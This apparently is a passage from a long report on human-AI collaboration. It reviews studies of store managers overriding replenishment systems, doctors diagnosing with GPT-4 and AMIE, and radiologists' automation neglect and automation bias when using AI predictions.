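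Companies can also block overrides that look like a known mistake. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examined orders for perishable goods at an upmarket European chain. Staff cut the system's proposed order 21% of the time when the product had run out in the previous week, compared with 15% otherwise. This seems backwards, since running out suggests that the shop ordered too little. The researchers think staff mistake sales for demand. If a shop sells its last 12 loaves by noon, the records show 12 sales but not the afternoon customers who left without bread.

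Cuts made after a product had run out were especially likely to make it run out again. In a simulation on additional data, blocking these cuts reduced shortages and raised the cost of holding stock only slightly. Some cuts after a shortage are sensible, for instance when a holiday has just ended, so a shop might ask staff for a reason before blocking a cut.

Other managers make the opposite mistake. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field study, found that store managers tended to inflate recommended orders. They also delayed recommended orders and rushed to place ones that the system didn't recommend. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, which covers an industry report from May 2026, says grocery managers override AI systems to avoid empty shelves. That could increase profit if a missed sale costs more than wasted food. It is harmful if managers get blamed for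 empty shelves but not for waste, because they will then order more than is best for the company.

Recommendations can help even when managers make the final decision. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) studied a chain that introduced a recommendation system in only some of its shops. Service levels, which measure how reliably a shop has products in stock, rose by 2.9% without extra inventory. Managers spent less time on ordering, and sales and revenue did not fall. The study compared managers with and without recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the system would have done better on its own.

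## Doctors diagnosing with a language model

Medical researchers can give the same written case to a doctor, a doctor with a chatbot, and the chatbot alone, so their trials can include the comparison that the convenience-store study lacked. In the best-known of these trials, doctors who could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored about the same as doctors who couldn't, and GPT-4 alone scored much higher than both groups. Doctors gained more from a language model in three other studies. Doctors using a model roughly matched the model alone in one of those three, but they did not beat it in any of the four studies.

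### Fifty doctors and six cases

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 doctors through email lists at three American medical centres. Of these, 26 were attendings, who have finished their training, and 24 were residents, who are still training in a specialty. The researchers randomly assigned 25 doctors to use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus and 25 to work without a language model. Both groups could consult their usual sources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases.

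The cases were based on real patients and came from a collection that other researchers had used in a well-known 1994 test of diagnostic programs. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. Each case gave the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results. Four doctors on the research team chose cases with several plausible diagnoses and left out extremely rare diseases. They also replaced phrases that would give the answer away, such as "livedo reticularis", which they described as a purple, red, lacy rash.

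Participants had to do more than name a disease. They listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis, and up to three next steps such as further tests. Two graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, marked it out of 19:

| Part of the answer | Points available |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
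| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

A score of 76% therefore means 76% of the points, not 76% of patients diagnosed correctly. A doctor who named the right disease but wrote nothing about the evidence would lose 12 of the 19 points.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After allowing for differences between doctors and between cases, the researchers estimated a benefit of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. For the final diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, but this estimate was also uncertain, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.8.

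GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, with an interval from 2 to 30 points.

### Why the AI-alone comparison was secondary

Goh and colleagues designed the trial to compare two groups of doctors, and chose a sample of 50 to have a good chance of detecting an 8-point difference between the groups. They collected much less evidence on GPT-4 alone. They ran one prompt three times on each of the six cases, which produced 18 answers, compared with 244 from the doctors. Their statistical model treated the three runs as repeated attempts by a single participant, which helps explain the wide interval.

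They also tested GPT-4 only against the doctors who worked without it, so the gap between doctors using GPT-4 (76%) and GPT-4 alone (92%) is just the difference between two medians. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), another review, calls the model-only comparison exploratory. GPT-4's lead is probably real, because a version of GPT-4 also scored close to 90% on the same cases a year later, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

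The model's lead may come partly from thoroughness. Nearly two-thirds of the points were for listing evidence, and a model can list findings for and against three diagnoses in seconds. A tired doctor with five more cases to finish may write down only the most important findings.

### Different prompts for the same model

GPT-4 had a different kind of expert human help when it was tested alone. The researchers wrote its instructions over several rounds of testing, following published advice on how to describe the task and its context. A doctor on the team then gave the model the case and the questions, and did not change its answers.

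Participants got a ChatGPT account but no training in writing prompts. Of the 25 doctors assigned to use GPT-4, 16 had never used a language model, had used one only once, or used one less than once a month. Doctors could use it as they liked, whether by pasting in the whole case or just asking what causes a lacy rash. GPT-4 could answer the short question only with a list of causes of lacy rashes, because the question didn't include the patient's history or blood tests.

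This makes the trial harder to interpret than the deepfake experiments, in which participants saw the same verdict that the researchers scored as AI alone. Teams in those experiments could do worse than the AI only by rejecting correct verdicts. In this trial, doctors may also have received worse answers from the model than the researchers did. If the advice was poor, doctors need better prompts, but if they rejected good advice, the final decision needs to be made in a different way.

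*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. Doctors who used language models more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while less experienced users gained nothing. That fits the prompting explanation, but the interval for the experienced group runs from −7 to 16, which includes zero. The researchers saved the doctors' chats, so one way to find out whether GPT-4 gave bad advice or the doctors ignored good advice would be to grade its replies.

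### Three more studies that scored AI alone

In a second trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested treatment decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, returned to the six diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to work with doctors. At Google, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested a medical model called AMIE. The last column shows how much of the AI's lead over doctors without AI the team gained:

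| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 10% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 36% | 43% | 44% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | about 60% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | about 80% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 34% | 52% | 59% | about 70% |

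The scores measure different things, so they can only be compared within a row. The shares are rough, particularly where the AI's lead was small or based on few answers.

### Treatment decisions

The treatment trial gave 92 doctors up to five cases each, with questions that often had no single right answer. For a suspicious spot on the lung, for example, an immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans may suit one with a short life expectancy. For each case, a panel of five experts agreed on which answers deserved credit. The lists of accepted answers were long, so a score of 43% does not mean a doctor failed.

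GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by an estimated 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). Doctors using GPT-4 did not clearly differ from GPT-4 alone. The model alone scored an estimated 0.9 points higher, with an interval from 7 points in the doctors' favour to 9 in the model's. The researchers had only 25 answers from the model alone, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

GPT-4 alone scored only about 8 points higher than doctors without it, a smaller lead than in the diagnosis trial, so doctors using it had less of a gap to close. The doctors also had basic instruction and live technical support, and those with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. The scoring may have helped them too. Graders gave credit for right answers but did not deduct points for wrong ones, so doctors could gain points by borrowing from GPT-4's long replies. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models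 for Personalized Surgical Care* warns that the tasks, the information, the scoring or the way doctors used the model could each explain why the two trials differed.

### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

Everett and colleagues tried to fix the problem found in the first trial. They gave GPT-4 instructions in advance for working with a doctor, so participants only had to paste in the case. GPT-4 produced its own diagnoses and next steps. It could then compare them with the doctor's in a table that showed where the two agreed and included a critique of each diagnosis. Doctors could ask GPT-4 questions before submitting their final answers.

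Of the 70 doctors in the trial, 27 read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and finally kept or revised their answers. The 75% score for doctors without AI comes from this second group's initial answers.

Both arrangements significantly outscored doctors without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a rounded median of 90%, and its lead over the teams was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the gap had closed, because the AI alone gave only 30 answers. The gap had probably shrunk a good deal, since it was 16 points on the same cases in the first trial.

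Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement. That is plausible, but the trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, and its participants were more familiar with generative AI than those in the first trial. About 39% used it every week, compared with 16% in the first trial. The group that answered first also had a second look at each case, which might have raised some scores even without AI.

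Doctors who read the AI's analysis first scored 3 points higher overall than those who answered first, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. Among doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's opinion raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

When the AI was asked second, it was told to analyse the case by itself before considering the doctor's answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had been given them, and 3% when it had not. A second opinion is most useful when it covers something the doctor has missed. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is less likely to do this, and the doctor may also take the agreement as confirmation.

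This problem is easy to avoid by having the program analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer. The doctor could still answer before seeing the analysis. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study in which combined diagnoses from doctors and language models beat those from either alone.

### Google's AMIE

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, was a version of Google's PaLM 2 model trained further on medical questions, conversations and patient notes. McDuff and colleagues tested it on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty specialists in internal medicine read the cases. For each case, they listed up to ten possible diagnoses without help, then revised the list using either ordinary search tools or AMIE. A list counted as right if it included the correct diagnosis.

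Doctors using AMIE added the correct diagnosis to 73 lists and dropped it from 11. With search tools, they added it to 37 and dropped it from 12. Based on these counts, accuracy rose from about 31% to 52% with AMIE, and from about 36% to 44% with search. AMIE alone was right on 59%, about 7 points more than doctors using it.

Doctors using AMIE scored lower than AMIE alone, even though they could see each case's images and tables and AMIE received only the main text. They could have matched its score by copying its ten suggestions. In interviews, doctors described filtering out suggestions they considered wrong or irrelevant. They also tended to stick to the list they had written before seeing AMIE's, and some asked follow-up questions that steered AMIE toward wrong answers.

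Specialists who compared the lists did not find that filtering made up for the loss of good suggestions by removing poor ones. They rated AMIE's own lists 4.34 out of 5 for appropriateness and the lists of doctors who used AMIE 4.06.

AMIE helped doctors think of more possible diagnoses, but it hardly helped them choose the right one. Doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first 25% of the time with AMIE and 24% with search tools, compared with 29% for AMIE alone.

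Some of AMIE's lead may come from having been trained on the cases, since the journal had published them. The researchers found 56 cases whose text did not overlap with the model's original training data. On these, AMIE scored 55% and doctors using it scored 52%. The gap might be smaller because the text did not overlap, but with so few cases it could also be chance.

### Members of the public using a chatbot

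People without medical training make far less use of a model's ability than doctors do. In an Oxford experiment, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public written scenarios about a sick person and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any source they would normally use at home.

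When the models received the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the group that didn't use them.

GPT-4o, one of the three models, mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, well below its rate when given the full scenario. Participants often left out important details. One person whose scenario described gallstones reported severe stomach pain after a takeaway meal but did not mention where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

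The second loss came after GPT-4o replied. Participants named a relevant condition about half as often as it had mentioned one, so many saw a right answer and did not use it. Chatbots typically offer several possibilities, and people without medical knowledge have little basis for choosing between them.

Doctors are less prone to the first loss because they know which details matter. A chatbot could also reduce it by asking better questions, but language models seem to be weak at interviewing. *MentalHospital* (2026) had 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts interview simulated psychiatric patients. On objective measures of clinical skill, the strongest specialised medical model scored 27 points below the trainees and 37 below the experts. Raters also preferred the experts' interviewing, but they rated the best models above the experts for diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment.

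### The pooled evidence

Reviews that combine many studies agree that AI usually helps doctors, but not that doctors with AI outperform both doctors alone and AI alone. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises an analysis of 52 clinical studies of medical AI in general. Teams rarely outperformed both, and junior doctors gained more than senior ones. Teams also did better when doctors saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgment first. That fits what doctors using AMIE reported about sticking to their original lists.

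But showing the AI's answer early has a risk. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The best order therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether doctors might recognise a pattern in its errors.

The same paper mentions a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models, which found possible benefits that depended on the task, with substantial uncertainty. Such averages combine studies of weak older models with studies of newer ones, which can hide the losses that appear when the AI is stronger. An earlier meta-analysis put the average accuracy of generative AI at 52.1%, with specialists 15.8% higher, according to Asia Research News' *Generative AI's diagnostic capabilities comparable to non-specialist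 doctors*.

Recent studies give more evidence of augmentation. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, mid-career doctors improved from 42% to 69% accuracy with a language model's help, and senior doctors from 59% to 83%. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, doctors from other specialties improved from 60% to 85% on treatment decisions. Expert stroke specialists, who had less room to improve, showed no significant gain. These results compare aided doctors with unaided doctors, not with the model alone.

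Doctors working with a chatbot did outperform both doctors alone and the chatbot alone in a study of writing rather than diagnosis. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations for simulated cases of end-of-life care. Raters preferred the chatbot drafts that doctors had revised, for both medical validity and empathy. This resembles the better results for creation tasks in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, although here, too, the doctor made the final decision.

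### Written cases and real patients

The main objection to the diagnosis trials is that a written case contains facts that a doctor normally has to find. Someone has already asked the patient about recent travel, felt the abdomen, ordered the right blood test and left out dozens of irrelevant details. Goh and colleagues give this as a reason not to use a language model for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight. Everett and colleagues add that models train on many texts in this style, which may give them an advantage they would not have with a patient.

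In these trials, "AI alone" therefore still relies on people to collect the facts that the model interprets. How well those facts are collected can determine whether the model outperforms a doctor. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it knows a crucial finding and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If a doctor obtains that finding in 95% of cases, the model will be right in 88%. If a chatbot interviewing the patient obtains it in only 60%, the same model will be right in 74%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would be less accurate than the model in the first case but more accurate in the second.

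The objection is a strong argument against replacing doctors, but it does not explain why doctors with AI scored below AI alone. In the trials that used GPT-4, the doctors and the model had the same written facts, and in the AMIE study the doctors had more information than the model. What lowered the teams' scores therefore happened after the information was collected.

Evidence from real patients is growing but still scarce. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help review 4,609 studies of such models in clinical medicine. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and the rest used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions. Just 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials.

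Tests on hospital records come closer to practice because nobody has selected and arranged the facts beforehand. The results have changed as models have improved. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* compared doctors with Llama 2 and other models of its generation on 80 real hospital cases, and the models scored 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors. In a more recent study by Brodeur and colleagues, a model built for step-by-step reasoning outperformed doctors on several tests, including real emergency department cases, according to *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*.

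Doctors still do better than newer models at some parts of diagnosis. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* examined records for patients with acute poisoning. The Chinese model DeepSeek scored 4.98 out of 5 for listing the diseases that doctors should consider, but doctors did significantly better at stating what the patient actually had. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 tended to include the correct diagnosis among the alternatives without choosing it as the main one. This is a good reason to keep a doctor involved if the doctor is better at choosing the main diagnosis, but doctors in the AMIE study were not.

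The contents of a record still depend on the doctor who wrote it. If that doctor never asked about a new medicine, neither a model nor another doctor can find it in the notes. Only studies done during actual consultations can test the whole process, from the first question to the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes for possible mistakes and others did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Clinicians still questioned and examined their patients themselves, so the result shows that a language model can improve care when people collect the facts, but not how the model would have done alone.

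A clinic could compare the model alone, clinicians alone and the two together without letting the model treat anyone. The system would save its own diagnosis for each patient before showing it to the clinician. Reviewers would later score that diagnosis and the clinician's final one, using test results and follow-up visits to establish what the patient had. To measure clinicians alone, the clinic could withhold the advice at randomly chosen visits. The model would still be working from facts that a clinician had collected, so the clinic would need a separate test of whether a chatbot could also interview patients.

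## Radiologists reading X-rays with AI predictions

In most of the chatbot trials, doctors and the model had the same written facts. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray often has information that the AI lacks, such as whether the patient has a cough, so combining the two could help more. But when 227 radiologists saw the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than most of them, they moved their answers toward those predictions and were no more accurate on average.

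### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited professional radiologists to read the X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. The radiologists gave the probability of each possible finding, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart or the tissue around it.

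In the study's four conditions, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and based its predictions only on the image. Before they started, the radiologists saw 50 examples of its predictions and read how its performance had compared with that of radiologists in earlier research.

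Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from 15 patients in each condition and never saw the same patient twice. This design can be used to estimate average effects, but not to measure how a prediction changes a radiologist's assessment of a particular patient. Another 33 radiologists therefore read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to let them forget the cases. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

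Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability of each finding and counted it as present if their average was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel, so a radiologist who spotted something the panel had missed would be scored as less accurate.

### Effects of the AI's predictions and the patient's history

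The AI had an AUROC of 85%, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions statistically with the radiologists' own probabilities raised the AUROC to 88%, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

Seeing the predictions brought radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. It did not significantly change their accuracy, and it made them about 4% slower. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average distance from the panel's answers by 4%, a small but statistically significant gain.

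The AI predictions had an average effect close to zero on radiologists' accuracy because gains on some cases cancelled losses on others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability near zero, and less accurate when it gave a mid-range probability. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced that of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent. The AI rarely gave a very high probability, so there is little evidence about those cases.

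Studies of breast images also disagree about whether AI helps radiologists on average. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant gain from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists reading 150 ordinary mammograms had a higher average AUROC with AI than without it.

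### Two errors in combining information

More information cannot make a perfect reasoner less accurate on average, since they can ignore whatever doesn't help. The losses therefore mean that radiologists combined the information badly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model based on odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. For example, a probability of 80% is odds of 4.

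Bayes' rule says to multiply your own odds by the strength of the new evidence. Here, the strength is how many times more likely the AI is to give that prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and the model puts a weight on each part:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

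A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's prediction far too little weight compared with their own judgment. If a prediction should have multiplied their odds by 10, they multiplied the odds by only 10^0.26, or about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*.

Some predictions did harm because radiologists also treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have already seen, although both come from the same X-ray. Automation neglect cannot explain this harm, because radiologists who react too weakly to a prediction still move in the right direction, so any decision they change is changed for the better.

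An invented example shows how this can mislead. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a cloudy patch on the X-rays of 160 patients with pneumonia and 160 without it, so a patient with a patch has a 50% chance of pneumonia. The AI gives 180 of the 1,000 patients a probability of 33%:

| Patients the AI rates at 33% | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist sees a patch | 40 | 80 |
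| Radiologist sees no patch | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 120 |

The radiologist is looking at a patch on the X-ray when the AI gives a 33% probability of pneumonia. On its own, this rating is evidence of pneumonia, because 30% of patients with pneumonia receive it (60 of 200), compared with 15% of patients without pneumonia (120 of 800). A radiologist who treats the rating as independent of the patch doubles the odds of pneumonia from 1:1 to 2:1, raising the probability from 50% to 67%.

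In the first row of the table, 40 of the 120 patients with both a patch and this rating have pneumonia, so the right answer is 33%. The AI's rating already reflects the patch, so the radiologist has counted the patch twice and raised the estimate from 50% instead of lowering it.

Automation neglect reduces the effect of this second error. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist in the example would go from 50% to about 55% instead of 67%. Persuading radiologists to give the AI more weight could therefore make this error worse in such cases unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

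The experiment contained many cases like this. In 22.5% of assessments, radiologists who treated the AI's prediction as independent would adjust in the wrong direction, and seeing the prediction increased radiologists' average error by 4 percentage points. In another 25%, they would adjust in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.5%, they would adjust in the right direction but could overshoot, and the error rose by 3 points. Weighted by their shares, these changes nearly cancel out.

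The evidence for the second error is indirect, because nobody can observe how a radiologist combines information. But the model that included this error fitted the radiologists' answers much better than two models in which they allowed for the overlap. In a theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show that the overlap between human and AI knowledge helps determine whether the AI's advice helps or harms people who make this error.

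### Assigning each case to the AI or a radiologist

If radiologists combine the two sources badly, a hospital might do better to keep them apart. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. The choice depended only on the AI's probability, and they made these assumptions about costs:

- A radiologist's reading costs $10, roughly what the researchers paid, with or without AI.
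- The AI's prediction costs nothing.
- A false alarm costs half as much as a missed finding. The researchers estimated this from the radiologists' own decisions about treatment.

The researchers did not know the dollar cost of a missed finding, so they tried a wide range of values. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should handle more cases, but their share levels off at 51%. The AI should decide the other 49% even when the cost of a radiologist's time hardly matters, because involving a radiologist does not improve those decisions. Radiologists should read most of their cases without seeing the AI's prediction.

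The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI would be very different if radiologists combined information perfectly. They would see the AI's prediction in most of the cases they handled, and the AI alone would decide only 21% of cases if each miss cost $10,000.

These shares apply to one finding at a time, but an X-ray can show several. If a radiologist has to look at the image anyway to check for a broken rib, letting the AI decide about airspace opacity may save little time. The $10 also excludes legal liability and the cost of installing and monitoring the system. The researchers assumed that radiologists would read the difficult cases the same way after the AI took over the easy ones.

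### Testing the assignment on a fact-checking task

In a second paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) developed a method that accounts for such changes in behaviour. They tested it on fact-checking instead of radiology because fact-checking has known answers and needs no medical training. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o supplied the AI's probabilities.

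The first stage measured how often people were right after seeing each probability. When GPT-4o gave a 50% chance that a statement was true, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI alone. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had simply followed it. The researchers therefore let the AI decide those statements and gave people the rest. The second stage compared this arrangement with others, using new participants:

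| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides where confident, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides where confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

The last arrangement achieved synergy, beating the AI alone by 1.6 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from deciding who handled which statement. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they handled added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. When people saw the probability for every statement and made every decision, they did better than people without AI but worse than the AI alone.

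People in this experiment also gave the AI too little influence, but for a different reason than in the radiology study. They gave its probabilities about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Such people need to learn how often they are wrong. Telling them that the AI is accurate would do little good, because they already know that.

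The gain from dividing the work may not last as AI improves. When the researchers recalculated the best arrangement with predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people received far fewer statements, and the team was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Other experiments have found radiologists trusting AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave readers a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

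| Readers | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists made fewer errors when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, misread over half of these mammograms. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the results do not show how many of these mammograms they would have misread without one. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests displaying the AI's confidence and making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions.

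In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme judged 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a real commercial AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in those images when they had the AI.

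False alarms from the AI did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Low suspicion scores from the AI may have reassured them. In one healthy case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the marks had scores of 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

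Explanations might help radiologists resist wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed the AI's advice in about a third of the cases where it was wrong, whether they saw it before or after making their own judgment. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut that rate by about half. These figures cover only cases where the AI was wrong, so they don't show whether the heatmaps also led radiologists to reject more good advice.

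### Too little trust and too much

The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different cases. Dratsch and colleagues and Taib and colleagues drew their main conclusions from cases where the AI was wrong, so accepting its prediction always counted as overreliance. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI across all cases, and the AI was right in most of them.

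Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 24 yes-or-no findings, and the AI is right on 16 of them. The radiologist switches to the AI's answer half the time, whether the AI is right or wrong, and so accepts four wrong predictions and rejects eight right ones. Researchers who studied only the eight cases where the AI was wrong would report that it misled the radiologist half the time. If they studied all 24, they would report that the radiologist should have trusted the AI more, because always following it would have produced four more right answers.

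In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, readers both accepted bad suggestions from the AI and rejected good ones. When the suggestion was right, they still gave a different rating about one time in five. If the rates in the table apply to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced readers got about 62% right, while accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%.

Experiments on overreliance also use far more AI errors than most radiologists would meet at work. The AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms in one experiment and 47% of the cases in the other. The results show how much harm an error can do, but the total harm in practice also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of X-ray reading, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback.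 At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases to lower overall accuracy. But missed cancers matter more than false alarms, and in the study by Taib and colleagues, the AI did harm by increasing misses.

Advising radiologists to trust the AI more in general, or less, would therefore reduce one error and increase the other. They need a way to tell which predictions to trust, or an arrangement that doesn't require them to make that judgment.

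### Differences between radiologists

AI predictions made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 48% improved. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of the participants to find out who benefits. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI ranged from an increase in error of about 1.3 points to a decrease of about 1.4 points. Without AI, radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

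Some of that spread is due to chance, but substantial differences remained after the researchers allowed for it. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict which radiologists gained from the AI. Their accuracy without AI did not reliably predict this either. The AI's accuracy did matter, because wrong predictions made radiologists' answers worse.

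Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill without AI on one set of patients and their gain from AI on another. Using the same patients for both can create a false link between low skill and large gains, because a radiologist who does unusually badly without AI will probably do better next time anyway, and the analysis would credit the AI. When Yu and colleagues used the same patients for both, they found a strong link.

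In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed all 227 radiologists by both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI when calibration was held constant, and better-calibrated ones gained more when accuracy was held constant. Accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, so the two patterns partly offset each other when he looked at accuracy alone.

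A difference of one standard deviation in skill was associated with a difference of 0.7 points in accuracy, and the same difference in calibration with 0.5 points. Both are large compared with the average gain of 0.5 points across all 15 findings the AI predicted. However, neither link was statistically significant among 140 radiologists chosen to match the earlier study, and neither shows that training people to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

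Large differences between radiologists also persist in ordinary practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US health system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. After five years, some still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

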